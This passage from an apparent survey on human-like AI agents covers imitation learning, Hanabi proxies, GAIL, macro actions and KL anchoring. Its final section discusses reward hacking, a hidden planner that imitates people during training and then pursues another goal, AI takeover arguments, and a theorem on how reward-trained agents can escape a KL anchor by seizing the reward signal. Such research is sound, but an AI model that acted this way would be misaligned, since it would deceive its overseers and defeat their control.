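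The lowest scores in the recordings are 1 for two players and 2 for three, so none of the recorded games ended in this kind of defeat. The clones still learned a good deal about how people play. One three-player clone averaged 7.2 points with copies of itself and 18.9 when it joined two stronger, human-like players. Its knowledge was useful as long as its partners kept the game in situations like those in the recordings. When three clones played together, they led one another into unfamiliar situations, so the compounding error of behaviour cloning came from three players' mistakes instead of one.

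The challenge repaired its clones by reinforcement learning. Each proxy started with the clone's weights and played 5 billion steps with copies of itself, minimising

(1 − λ) · L_RL + λ · KL(clone‖proxy),

where L_RL is the usual reinforcement-learning loss and λ was between 0.1 and 0.3. Afterwards, the three-player proxies scored zero in only 0.27% of games. Their average score rose from about 6 to 21, close to the 22.9 that people averaged in the recordings.

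### Is the repaired player still human?

The repaired proxies predict human moves slightly less well than the clones did. Accuracy fell from 67% to 63% for two players and from 51% to 44% for three. A separate experiment with two-player agents shows how this depends on λ. Its agents all started from the same clone, which predicted 67.4% of human moves and averaged 19.5 points when playing with itself.

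| λ | Human moves predicted | Zero scores in 5,000 games | Perfect scores in 5,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 0 | 143 |
| 0.01 | 43.3% | 0 | 247 |
| 0.08 | 57.1% | 0 | 1,351 |
| 0.2 | 63.4% | 0 | 1,821 |
| 0.3 | 65.6% | 3 | 1,564 |
| 0.7 | 66.8% | 113 | 1,166 |

Without the penalty, an agent that started as a clone of human players learned a way of playing that never scored zero with its own copies but coordinated badly with the clone. With penalty weights between 0.2 and 0.3, the agents lost very little accuracy and almost never collapsed. The three-player proxies used weights of only 0.1 and 0.15, although their clones were the weakest, so reinforcement learning probably shaped their behaviour more than it did that of the two-player proxies.

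The researchers also compared how much people and the proxies know about a card's colour and rank when they play it, on a scale from 0 to 1. In three-player games, people averaged 0.42 and both proxies averaged 0.44. When they could give a hint, people did so 49% of the time and the proxies 46% to 47%. In one game that the researchers went through move by move, the proxy followed the players' published conventions 88% of the time.

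These comparisons support the view that the proxies play much like people overall, but they don't cover the part of the game that the repair changed. Accuracy on recorded games is measured only in states that people reached, while the repair matters most in other states. In those states, the proxy learned from reward how to avoid losing. A person might also avoid losing there, but perhaps in a different way. The challenge lists games between the proxies and real people as future work.

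A high score with the proxies doesn't show that an agent plays like people, either. Among agents limited to the challenge's public recordings, the best two-player partner for the proxies came from off-belief learning, which uses no human data. This method trains agents in levels. The first level takes every hint literally, and each later level can read more into hints. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* reports that the level-4 agent averaged 21.04 points with the proxies. A clone trained on 1,000 human games predicted people's moves better but averaged only 2.12.

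*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with a second stand-in, the Will-Hanabi bot. Members of the Hanabi community wrote it to follow the conventions that players use, so it tests more directly whether an agent knows those conventions.

### Conventions that cloning loses

An average over all moves can hide the loss of a rare habit. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, looked for such losses in October 2026. For each card played, they calculated the probability that it would fail if hints had only their literal meaning. They averaged these probabilities and subtracted the actual failure rate. The difference, which they call the *convention gap*, is large when players understand more from a hint than its literal meaning.

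The most striking example matches a convention called the finesse. A player hints at one card to signal that the partner should play another, whose position in the hand they agreed on beforehand. When people played an unhinted card straight after a colour hint about another card, the literal calculation predicted that the play would fail 69.6% of the time, but it failed only 5.7% of the time. Off-belief agents rarely make this play, even at level 5.

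Fukushima and Puphal then cloned human play from 1,700 of the challenge's public two-player games. As a control, they cloned the level-5 agent with the same network, settings and amount of data. They registered their predictions before training either clone.

The common convention survived. When a partner gives a colour hint about someone's newest card, players usually take it to mean "play this now". In this situation the human clone had a gap of 59.9 points, slightly above the level-5 agent's 56.8. The rarer conventions did not survive:

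| Situation | Share of plays in the human games | Gap in the human games | Gap for the human clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a colour hint about a different card | 1.1% | 48.9 | −5.7 |
| After a rank hint about a different card | 0.8% | 39.9 | −8.1 |
| Newest card, no hint about it | 1.1% | 37.2 | −32.0 |
| Older card, no hint about it | 0.7% | 35.3 | −17.6 |

A negative gap means the clone's plays failed more often than the literal calculation predicted. When the clone played its newest card without a hint, it was wrong 95.5% of the time. It had learned that people sometimes make such plays, but not when they make them.

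The control clone kept most of the level-5 agent's habits. Across situations, its gaps had a correlation of 0.93 with the agent's. Cloning with this network and this much data can therefore preserve conventions. Fukushima and Puphal attribute the losses to the rarity of the situations. With roughly 23 successful plays per game, 1,700 games contain only about 300 to 400 examples of each situation in the table.

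However, this test could fail to detect the finesse even if the human clone had learned it. The clone scored zero in every game with a copy of itself, so the researchers measured it alongside the level-5 agent. That agent hardly ever uses the finesse, and its hints about other cards probably don't mean what a human partner's would. A clone that had learned the finesse perfectly could respond to such a hint by playing the wrong card. The control clone did better with the same partner (+2.6 on unhinted newest cards), but it had learned from an agent that shares the partner's conventions. Games with a human partner, or with a program that uses the finesse, would show whether the human clone had failed to learn the finesse or was misled by its partner's hints.

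More games help, at least for clones of machine play. The correlation between the clone's gaps and the original agent's was 0.84 with 1,858 games, 0.92 with 5,000 and 0.97 with 20,000. There is no such series for human play, and the level-5 agent rarely enters the situations where the human clone failed, so the trend is little evidence that more games would help there.

The challenge's two-player proxies learned from about 60 times as many games as the human clone. Those games would include some 16,000 to 26,000 examples of each rare situation. The clones behind these proxies may well have learned the finesse, but Fukushima and Puphal did not test them. If the clones missed it, the KL penalty would not add it, because the penalty keeps the proxy close to the clone, not to the recorded players.

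### What each remedy assumes

Every way of filling a gap in the recordings replaces missing data with an assumption, and the assumption determines where the remedy will fail.

Designers can reduce how much data a model needs by choosing its inputs by hand, as Carroll and colleagues did for their Overcooked clones. This assumes the designer knows what people pay attention to, and the model can't learn to respond to anything left out. Designers can also write the behaviour itself. Chang, Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous Training of Mixed-Role Human Actors in a Partially-Observable Environment*, tested both approaches in a version of Overcooked in which a waiter takes orders and a chef cooks. One artificial chef learned which dishes to make from the games of 14 people. The other followed the waiter's recommendations by a fixed rule. Both used the same planning software to cook.

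On a scale from 0 to 1, teams with the rule-based chef earned 0.29 more in tips than teams with the learned one, and teams with a human chef earned a further 0.13. The waiters nevertheless rated the two artificial chefs about equally, and generally below human chefs. The hand-written rule made the chef more competent, but the waiters did not find it more human-like. The learned chef may also have done worse because the 14 people who supplied its data had played both roles at once, so they knew things that a chef in the real game would not.

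To fill gaps in the recordings with competent play, Yang and colleagues first train a self-play agent in many different kitchens, then start cloning from its weights. Cloning normally starts from random weights, which amounts to assuming that people act at random unless the data show otherwise. Yang and colleagues assume instead that people are closer to optimal than to random, so the model only has to learn from the recordings how people fall short of optimal play.

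One test used a simulated person with parameters partly fitted to real players. The models trained on 20 games from 20 kitchens and received the full state of the kitchen as 910 numbers, without hand-picked features. In five new kitchens, ordinary clones delivered no soups. Clones that started from the self-play agent delivered soups, and their scores were much closer to the simulated person's. Agents trained with these better clones worked best with the simulated person in almost every kitchen, sometimes by a small margin. Agents trained with the ordinary clones did worse than plain self-play agents.

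Yet the two kinds of clone had almost the same prediction loss, so a developer who compared only the losses would have had no reason to prefer the one that could cook. The simulated person waited in about 55% of time steps, and the ordinary clone achieved a low loss largely by assigning too high a probability to waiting.

The assumption of competence is reasonable for a task with one good solution, but riskier where several conventions work equally well, because the self-play agent will have settled on one of them by chance. Where recordings are missing, the human model may keep that agent's convention. A self-play prior for Hanabi, for example, would be unlikely to contain the finesse. No real people took part in this study, so it is also unknown how well the method handles mistakes the simulated person didn't make.

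Data augmentation creates new examples by altering recorded ones in ways that shouldn't change the right answer. The Hanabi challenge shuffled the colours at random during cloning. With five colours, each game has 120 equivalent versions. Shuffling assumes that players treat all colours alike, and if they favoured one, it would erase the habit. It also can't produce a finesse from games that contain none. Pomerleau's shifted road images did create states that the driver had never been in, but only because the right steering could be calculated from geometry.

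Where people have written their conventions down, a model can learn them from the text. Chirra and colleagues gave language models a description of the Hanabi community's basic conventions, and the models wrote programs to play the game, tested them in self-play and revised them. These programs did better with the Will-Hanabi bot than earlier agents. The researchers then trained a self-play agent with a penalty for departing from such a program's moves, and it scored highest with both the bot and the challenge's proxies.

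A written rule can cover a situation that appears in one game out of a thousand, so written rules are a promising way to model rare conventions. This approach assumes that the rules are complete and that people follow them. Hanabi players teach their conventions from a published guide, but no such guide exists for the small signals drivers use to negotiate a gap in traffic.

None of these remedies shows what people do in states that only the agent reaches. Finding out requires recording people in those states, either by having them label the agent's states, as in DAgger, or by letting them take over. Such recording requires the fewest assumptions about behaviour, but it still assumes that a person who suddenly takes control of a car standing sideways acts as they would if they had got into that position themselves. The recordings also go out of date, because each new version of the agent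 makes different mistakes and so reaches different states.

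## How do the methods compare when tested side by side?

In their pure forms, the main ways of using human behaviour differ in what they need and how they tend to fail:

| | Behaviour cloning | GAIL | Oracle learning (DAgger) | KL anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human data | Many recordings, with actions | Few recordings; actions are optional | Answers in the agent's own states, from people or from a model trained on recordings | Enough recordings to clone an anchor |
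| Simulator | No | Yes, for a lot of practice | Yes, or a real system that is safe to practise on | Yes, for a lot of practice |
| Task reward | No | Optional | Optional | Yes |
| Live access to an oracle | No | No | Yes | Only to the frozen human model |
| Can exceed the demonstrators | Rarely | Rarely, without a task reward | Rarely exceeds the oracle, without a task reward | Yes |
| Main failure | One mistake leads to unfamiliar states and more mistakes | The discriminator relies on irrelevant differences | The oracle guesses in unfamiliar states | The anchor is confident but wrong in unfamiliar states |

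Researchers rarely test behaviour cloning, GAIL and oracle learning against one another in their pure forms. Most of their agents combine two or three of the methods, and the most carefully controlled comparisons measure skill rather than how human-like the agents are.

### Rankings by skill

Tuning can decide a comparison, because a method adjusted for weeks will often beat one run with default settings. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank (2024) reduced this problem by rebuilding six imitation methods on the same reinforcement learning algorithm and giving each the same tuning budget. They tested the methods on standard simulated control tasks with different numbers of recordings.

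GAIL, with its later improvements, did well at every amount of data. AdRIL, a simpler method with one important setting to tune, was also competitive. Behaviour cloning remained a strong baseline when there were plenty of recordings, which is consistent with Ho and Ermon's finding that GAIL's lead was largest with the fewest recordings.

The demonstrations in these tasks came from trained agents, and Orsini and colleagues warn that methods selected on such data may perform poorly with human demonstrations.

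In *Hybrid of Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for Human-Like Agents*, Dossa, Lian and colleagues (2020) found that GAIL could imitate the scripted drivers in a racing game. But when trained on almost four hours of one person's driving, it scored an average of 527, compared with the person's 637. They suspect that the person's policy was too complex for a standard network.

Benchmarks can also penalise an agent for working at a human pace. In the hammering task that Guo and colleagues used, people took an average of 451 steps to drive in the nail, but the benchmark counts any attempt that takes more than 200 steps as a failure. A perfect copy of the average person would never succeed, so the behaviour clone's success rate of zero is weak evidence that it couldn't hammer.

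When Guo and colleagues raised the step limit to 450, the success rate of one of their human-like agents rose from 56% to 72%. A limit of 450 steps is still slightly below the human average.

### Mixing a person with a stronger player

Dossa and colleagues wanted an agent that played better than a person but still looked human. They trained one agent on reward alone, then trained a second to imitate both the first and a human player.

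For two simple games, the loss in each state was

α · (loss for the reward-trained agent's action probabilities) + (1 − α) · (loss for the person's action).

The policy that minimises this loss is a weighted average of the two players' policies. Suppose the person went left, while the reward-trained agent would go left with probability 0.1 and right with probability 0.9. With α = 0.5, the new agent goes left 55% of the time and right 45%, so it may keep switching direction. In an apple-collecting game, intermediate values of α produced worse play than imitating either player alone. Dossa and colleagues chose α = 0.93, the smallest value they tried that outscored the person.

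The reward-trained agent could have served as an oracle in any state, but the researchers used it only for states from the human recordings, which gave better and more consistent results. The new agent was therefore not trained to recover from its own mistakes.

In the racing game, they used GAIL instead. The discriminator learned to distinguish the new agent's driving from an equally weighted mixture of the person's driving and the reward-trained agent's.

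Twenty-six judges tried the games, then watched two short clips of each player and labelled each clip "human" or "machine". One judge missed the apple game. The second game, *Gopher*, involves filling holes to protect carrots.

| Player | Apple game: score | Judged human | Gopher: score | Judged human | Racing: score | Judged human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 18.7 | 32 of 50 | 23.9 | 29 of 52 | 637 | 26 of 52 |
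| Reward only | 36.3 | 4 of 50 | 40.3 | 17 of 52 | 820 | 16 of 52 |
| Imitation only | 17.6 (BC) | 27 of 50 | 23.9 (BC) | 31 of 52 | 527 (GAIL) | 27 of 52 |
| Hybrid | 22.0 | 22 of 50 | 26.1 | 31 of 52 | 661 | 32 of 52 |

The hybrid outscored the person in all three games, but it closed only 13% to 19% of the gap between the person and the reward-trained agent. In the apple game, judges also mistook the hybrid for a human less often than they did the behaviour clone.

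The judges reliably identified only the agents trained on reward alone, because of their fast reactions and mechanical movements. In the racing game, they labelled the real person "human" exactly half the time, so the hybrid's 32 "human" labels out of 52 do not show that it was more convincing than the person or the GAIL agent. The study also can't show whether behaviour cloning or GAIL is more convincing, because no game included both.

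### Building behaviour from human movements

Guo and colleagues restrict the agent more directly. Their method, *macro action quantization*, lets it act only in short sequences learned from people. The best version works as follows:

1. The program cuts the human recordings into overlapping sequences of nine actions and stores each with the state in which it began.
2. A network called the encoder turns a state and its sequence into a list of 256 numbers, e. The program replaces e with the closest entry, c, in a "codebook" of 16 such lists.
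3. A second network, the decoder, receives c and the state, and tries to reproduce the nine actions.
4. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to choose one of the 16 entries. The decoder turns the chosen entry and the current state into nine actions, and the agent carries out all nine before choosing again.

The encoder, codebook and decoder learn together by minimising

‖m − m̃‖² + ‖ē − c‖² + 0.25 · ‖e − c̄‖²,

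where m is the recorded sequence, m̃ is the decoder's version, and a bar marks a value that training treats as fixed. The first term makes the copy accurate. The second moves the codebook entry towards the encoder's output, and the third keeps the encoder's output close to the entry.

The same entry can produce different movements near the door handle and far from it, because the decoder also receives the state. But in any one state the agent has only 16 options, whatever the reward. In states unlike the recordings, the decoder has to extrapolate, so its movements may not be human-like.

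### Similarity, success and judges

The tests used a simulated hand that opened a door, hammered a nail, twirled a pen and moved a ball. Each task had 25 human recordings, 22 for training and 3 for measuring similarity. Guo and colleagues added their sequences to three reinforcement learning algorithms. SAC learns from reward alone, IQL trains on the recordings first and then practises, and RLPD draws half its training examples from the recordings and half from practice.

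The table gives averages over the four tasks. Similarity is the rescaled time-warping score, on which a random agent gets 0. The last column comes from 19 judges who saw an agent and a person side by side, so chance is 50%.

| Agent | Similarity of states | Similarity of actions | Success | Mistaken for the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (training recordings) | 0.62 | 0.75 | 100% | – |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.16 | 0.49 | 11% | 24% |
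| SAC | −0.49 | −0.26 | 19% | 19% |
| SAC with human sequences | 0.56 | 0.76 | 28% | 34% |
| IQL | 0.21 | 0.52 | 14% | 13% |
| IQL with human sequences | 0.63 | 0.82 | 39% | 32% |
| RLPD | 0.10 | 0.34 | 68% | 24% |
| RLPD with human sequences | 0.56 | 0.78 | 52% | 39% |

The similarity scores in the first row are calculated from the raw distances that Guo and colleagues list for the training recordings. In principle a person should score about 1, but the reference distance comes from only three recordings and probably includes each recording's distance of zero from itself. A score of about 0.6 for states is therefore close to what a person would get, and all three agents with human sequences reached or nearly reached it.

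Access to human recordings doesn't by itself make an agent human-like. RLPD trained on them throughout and had the highest success rate, but its movements were only slightly closer to people's than random movements were. It used the recordings as examples of how to earn reward, and nothing in its training favoured the human way of earning it.

The human sequences made RLPD more human-like but reduced its success rate from 68% to 52%. Much of the loss came from the hammering task, which has a short time limit. SAC and IQL became more human-like and more successful, perhaps because their training included fewer useless movements.

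When Guo and colleagues cut the sequences used with RLPD to a single action, state similarity was still 0.46, compared with 0.10 for ordinary RLPD, but the success rate fell to 25%. Most of the gain in similarity therefore came from restricting the agent to human-like actions, while longer sequences mainly helped it finish the task.

The method also depends on good recordings. With all the training data, the RLPD version opened the door in 93% of attempts. It succeeded in 48% with a random quarter of the data, or five or six recordings, and in 3% with the quarter that had earned the lowest reward. Similarity fell less, from 0.76 with all the data to 0.65 with the random quarter and 0.51 with the lowest-reward quarter.

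The judges' verdicts broadly agree with the similarity scores but are less precise. Each agent appeared in 76 comparisons, so its percentage has a margin of error of about 10 points. The 15-point lead of RLPD with human sequences over ordinary RLPD is probably real, but the differences among the three agents with human sequences could be due to chance.

In a second test, the judges also compared agents with one another. People won 74% of their comparisons and RLPD with human sequences won 71%, which Guo and colleagues describe as comparable. But these percentages depend on the opponents, and several of the agents were easy to beat.

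### A second codebook

*Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (May 2026) adds a codebook of finer movements. In the versions for IQL and RLPD, this codebook has 64 entries, each linked to the closest of the 16 original coarse entries. The policy chooses a fine entry, and the program looks up the linked coarse entry, which the decoder turns into actions.

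State similarity rose by 0.03 to 0.07 for the three algorithms. The success rate rose from 28% to 32% with SAC, from 52% to 61% with RLPD and from 39% to 68% with IQL.

The reason for the improvement is unclear. The decoder receives only the coarse entry, so the agent still has at most 16 options in any state. When the RLPD policy chose directly among the coarse entries, its similarity was 0.58 and its success rate was 51%, almost the same as with the original method. Most of its gain therefore came from giving the policy several entries that lead to the same movement. Having these duplicates may make learning easier, but each result comes from only three training runs per task.

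Three-quarters of IQL's gain in success came from hammering, where its success rate rose from 0% to 87%. The researchers chose the size of the fine codebook using the same four tasks, and with 32 fine entries the agent succeeded at hammering only 27% of the time. If they kept the 200-step limit, as their shared set-up suggests, the successful agent hammered more than twice as fast as the average person. It still scored 0.94 for similarity of actions, because time warping largely ignores differences in pace.

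A new group of 22 judges mistook the RLPD agent with two codebooks for a person in 43% of comparisons, and the version with one codebook in 37%. The judges made 528 comparisons spread over ten agents, so this gap could easily be chance. The clips came from each agent's top five runs out of 25, ranked by success and human-likeness, so the judges saw the agents at their best.

The new judges also compared people with the six agents that used human sequences, leaving out the weaker agents. People won 71% of the time and the best new agent won 54%. The RLPD agent that had won 71% in the 2025 test now won 48%, so its near-tie with people had depended on weak opponents.

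The human clips were imperfect too, because people had controlled the simulated hand remotely, which made some movements jerky. One judge mistook a real person for a machine because the hand overshot its target twice and had to be corrected.

### One model for each player

These studies compare agents with people in general, but in *Mirror Mode in Fire Emblem*, Smid, van der Putten and Plaat (2025) tried to copy individual players in a simplified version of a commercial strategy game. Two teams of four units take turns on a grid of 48 squares, and each unit can wait, move or attack.

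Six players each recorded five rounds against a rule-based opponent. The software mirrored the map, so every move produced four training examples. The researchers trained a separate agent for each player using behaviour cloning, GAIL and a task reward together, so the results can't show which of the three contributed most.

The researchers tried different combinations in short preliminary runs, but they judged imitation by the discriminator's loss. Adding the task reward improved play and pushed the loss towards zero, which they took as a sign of worse imitation. The loss is an indirect measure of imitation because it depends on how good the discriminator is as well as on the agent's behaviour.

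In the final test, three of the six agents moved about as often as the players they had learned from. Most also lost units at a similar rate. But the agents rarely attacked, though the players often did.

Part of the reason may be how the game handled errors. To attack, an agent had to choose the attack action, a suitable square and a target within reach. If the combination was impossible and no other square would work, the game turned the attack into a move or a wait. A badly chosen move still counted as a move. The recorded players also faced an opponent that attacked whenever it could, while the agents faced people.

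Agents that won more often did not consistently resemble their players more closely. Smid (2025), in *Mirror Mode*, a thesis on the same experiment, reports training win rates of about 40% to 60%. The agent with the lowest rate was among the three that best matched their players' movement.

Twelve people tried the new opponents. Half played against a copy of themselves and half against a copy of someone else. Some in the first group recognised their own habit of retreating or holding back, and the group as a whole found the enemy's tactics more predictable, on average, than the second group did. Most participants were more satisfied with these opponents than with the rule-based one, but Smid reports that the difference was not statistically significant.

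### Penalties written by hand

Designers can also make an agent more human-like without any recordings, by listing its unnatural habits and penalising them:

r = r_task − w · c,

where c measures the unwanted behaviour and w sets the size of the penalty. Guo and colleagues cite two examples. One team penalised actions it had identified as non-human, and Ho, Hsieh and colleagues used an adaptive cost to discourage the shaking and spinning they had seen in their banana-collecting agents.

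The penalty for a habit must be larger than the reward the habit adds. Suppose spinning on the spot lets an agent find a banana worth 1 point at step 20 instead of step 30. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, spinning adds about 0.08 to the discounted reward, so a penalty of 0.1 would stop it but 0.05 would not. A much larger penalty might also stop the agent from turning round when a person would.

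This approach can work very well in a narrow task. It produced the walking agent in *Navigates Like Me*, which judges could not tell from a person. None of the agents that used human sequences did as well overall, although the tasks were too different for a fair comparison.

Hand-written penalties require a designer to notice each fault and find a way to measure it. A penalty for spinning doesn't stop an agent from opening a door with the back of its hand. Human recordings can rule out faults that nobody has thought of, but only if the method makes the agent stay close to the recordings. Neither study of human sequences included an agent trained with hand-written penalties, so they don't show which approach gives better results for the same effort.

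### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares all four methods (behaviour cloning, GAIL, oracle learning and anchoring) for both skill and human-likeness using the same human recordings. In driving, for example, Cornelisse and colleagues compared anchored self-play with the imitation model SMART but didn't include GAIL or DAgger. In Overcooked, Strouse and colleagues compared fictitious co-play with training alongside cloned partners, so they tested the choice of training partner rather than the imitation method.

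Combining results from separate studies doesn't fill the gap. Between them, several teams have tested clones, versions of GAIL, anchored agents and agents with human sequences on opening a door with a simulated hand. But with about 25 demonstrations in each study, the clone succeeded in 2% of attempts in Guo and colleagues' tests, while a clone's average actions opened the door in about 80% of attempts in Rudner and colleagues' work. This difference between two versions of the same method may come from the network, the training or the test conditions, and it is so large that it could hide any difference between methods.

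A fair test would give every method the same recordings, simulator and tuning budget, and enough time to finish the task at a human pace. For oracle learning, the testers would also need to decide how to count human effort, since an hour spent labelling an agent's mistakes provides different information from an hour of recorded play. The test would have to report success and human-likeness separately, because a combined score could be the same for a clumsy imitator and a skilled agent that doesn't move like a human.

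## Does staying close to human behaviour make an agent safe?

Human-likeness matters because people have to predict agents and work with them, but some researchers also see it as a safeguard against *reward hacking*, in which an agent scores highly in a way its designers did not intend. This can happen because a reward rarely captures everything the designers care about. The car that reverses across the junction is a mild example. An agent that does only what a person would do has fewer ways to exploit a faulty reward, because most of them are things that people don't do. A behaviour clone is trained without a reward, so it has none to exploit.

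### The case for imitation

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter apply this reasoning to the most extreme risk, that an AI system takes control of humanity and then causes or allows human extinction. No person has ever gained such control, and very few would accept extinction if they had it, so an AI that did both would be imitating people very poorly. Because training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, Cohen and Hutter conclude that an advanced one would very probably not do both.

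Cohen and Hutter are much more worried about agents that plan over long periods to maximise a reward than about imitators. Training makes those planning agents as competent as possible, and a very competent one might secure its reward by removing anyone who could interrupt it. They want regulators to restrict such agents without burdening imitators.

The argument doesn't cover smaller harms. People speed, lie and steal, and an accurate imitator would too. The argument also depends on the imitation being accurate, and many of the clones in earlier sections got stuck against walls or lost card games in ways that people did not. Such failures are unlikely to lead an agent to plan a world takeover, but they can cause accidents such as car crashes.

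### Could an imitator become a planner?

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger (2019) raises the most important objection. People plan, so a flexible model that imitates their decisions well should learn something like their planning process, though probably with some errors. Suppose a person plans a week ahead and stops once the result is good enough. "Plan" is a simpler rule than "plan a week ahead and stop when it's good enough", so a learner that favours simple explanations might leave out the limits. The result would be a planner with goals that no person has, and it might seek power because power is useful for many goals. Krueger is unsure how serious this is, noting that the errors might be harmless and that developers could choose a type of model that can't plan in this way.

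Cohen and Hutter reply that the recordings of human behaviour would contradict the simpler rule of unlimited planning. For most goals, unlimited planning would mean taking over the world to guarantee success, and even the most careful human work looks nothing like that. A learner could keep the rule only by applying it in a few contexts and using human-like planning everywhere else. That combination is more complicated than using human-like planning throughout.

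This is a good reply if the learner checks every hypothesis against all its data. But a neural network may learn in stages, first that people plan and only later how limited their planning is. A capable network might be dangerous between those two stages.

Cohen and Hutter also answer five other arguments, which they trace to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Evan Hubinger and colleagues, Paul Christiano and Gwern Branwen:

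| Origin | Argument | Cohen and Hutter's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Good prediction requires choosing what to think about. The part that chooses might seize resources in order to predict better. | Its choices have only ever affected a computation, so it has no reason to model any effect on the outside world. |
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | A system that can simulate a person planning contains a planner, which might pursue its own ends. | The planner only outputs plans. Nothing in the imitator carries them out. |
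| Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 | A hidden planner might imitate people during training to protect its weights, then pursue another goal in use. | During training, its only job would be to approve the human-like output. That job needs no planner, so training would wear the planner away. |
| Christiano, 2016 | The learner might explain its data as a broadcast by intelligent beings, who could later slip in harmful errors. | The same explanation without the beings is simpler. |
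| Branwen, 2022 | A model that imitates text might treat its own past as the opening of a story about an AI that takes over, and continue the story. | Human authors don't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of one doesn't either. |

Christiano and Branwen present their scenarios only as possibilities, and Hubinger and colleagues were writing about reinforcement learning agents. Cohen and Hutter are least certain about the hidden planner, because their reply depends partly on how the network is built. The reply to Branwen is also weaker for lesser harms, because a story's author knows how to delete files and a language model with access to a computer could do it. None of these arguments is based on experiments, and they all concern systems that only imitate.

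### Language models and the disappearing penalty

A language model starts out as a behaviour clone of human writers. The state is the text so far, the action is the next word fragment, or *token*, and the loss is the same negative log-likelihood used to train a cloned driver. Developers then usually apply behaviour cloning again, using example answers. Self-play fine-tuning, a counterpart to GAIL, trains the model to favour the example answers over those of its own earlier version. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* that this method is a form of adversarial imitation.

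Most developers then add reinforcement learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the pipeline behind InstructGPT, an early model of this kind. Its developers fine-tuned a model on example answers, trained a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and used those predictions as the reward, minus a KL penalty for departing from a reference model. *MONA* (2025), a study of reward hacking, notes that the starting policy in such training often comes from what amounts to imitation learning. The reference model therefore serves as an anchor, as the cloned driver did in anchored self-play.

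GRPO, a popular algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, originally included the penalty to prevent reward hacking. But *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the teams behind two 2025 models, GLM-4.5 and Olmo, left it out.

Of four specialised projects from May and June 2026, two keep the penalty and two do not. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, removed it because the model and its reference copy did not both fit in the memory of the project's two processors. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains a model to use tools while reasoning, sets the penalty's weight to zero. Its algorithm still limits the size of each update, but many small updates can add up to a large change. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a model for materials science, keeps the penalty, partly to prevent "exploitative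 outputs". *ReviewGuard* (2026), a model for peer review, keeps it with a weight of 0.1.

A KL penalty doesn't always keep a model close to human behaviour. The controlled experiments in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalise departures from the policy that produced the latest batch of data. This stabilises training, and without it GRPO's error rose over time when rewards were rare. But the reference policy changes as the model trains, so the penalty doesn't keep the model close to where it started.

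These examples show that developers sometimes drop the penalty for practical reasons unrelated to safety. There are too few of them to establish how common the penalty is now or what the leading companies do.

### What a clone cannot rule out

Even a strict penalty may fail if the anchor is a learned model of people. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) traces part of the problem to the direction of the divergence. Cloning makes KL(people‖clone) small, but a safety argument needs KL(agent‖people) to be small. Suppose people never reverse across the junction, and the clone does so 1% of the time but otherwise matches them. KL(people‖clone) is then only about 0.01, and an agent that copies the clone exactly receives no penalty. Yet KL(agent‖people) is infinite, because the agent sometimes does something that people never do.

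More careful learning doesn't solve this. A *Bayesian* imitator averages the predictions of many hypotheses about the person, weighting each by its initial plausibility and by how well it has predicted the recorded actions. One hypothesis might be that a driver behaves normally until a traffic light turns purple, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. No light has ever turned purple, so this hypothesis has predicted every recorded action as well as "the driver behaves normally" has. The recordings can't rule it out, so the imitator has to leave it some weight, say 1 in 1,000.

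If a light does turn purple, a reward-trained agent can start behaving in this way. The imitator gives any sequence of actions at least a thousandth of the probability that the strange hypothesis gives it, so the agent's total penalty is at most ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, however long it continues. Over 10,000 steps, that averages at most 0.0007 per step. Most of the penalty comes at the beginning, because after a few strange actions the imitator assigns the hypothesis a probability near 1 and predicts more strange actions.

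An imitator acting alone would follow the strange hypothesis only about as often as the weight it gives that hypothesis would imply. Reinforcement learning favours behaviour that earns more reward, so it can turn a remote possibility into the agent's normal behaviour. Cohen and Hutter, who also worked on the 2024 paper, can therefore defend pure imitation and distrust a reward-trained agent kept close to an imitator without contradicting themselves.

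The paper's main theorem uses an idealised imitator called Solomonoff induction. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis and gives a program of n bits a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simple explanations start ahead. Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time. For any reward level v below the maximum, some policy earns more than v from that point on with a total penalty, in bits, of at most

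K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ) + d.

Here K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, U is the quantity the agent maximises, ξ is the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far, and d is a small constant. The purple light is an example of E. It is unprecedented, and it is easy to describe, so K(E) is small.

The bound doesn't depend on how safely the recorded people behaved. More recordings help only by leaving fewer simple events that have yet to occur, and this happens extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Developers who collect much more data can therefore allow the agent only a slightly larger total penalty.

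The theorem shows that such a policy exists. The policy is dangerous only if near-maximal reward is harmful, for instance because the surest way to get it is to seize control of the reward signal, and if the agent is capable enough to find that strategy. Real networks may also treat unfamiliar situations differently from Solomonoff induction, which is impossible to compute exactly.

Changing the measure of distance doesn't help. If developers limit the agent's total variation distance from the anchor, which is based on absolute differences in probability, the only actions the agent makes more likely are those that maximise reward. This happens even when the anchor is a perfect model of people.

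### The teacher who stopped talking

To test these ideas, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation. Mixtral, an openly available language model, wrote the student's lines and also served as the anchor. A classifier rated how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the agent's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

A fixed penalty per token did not work. Either the agent found a high reward that swamped the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned anything. The researchers therefore built a policy that kept the total divergence within a budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms.)

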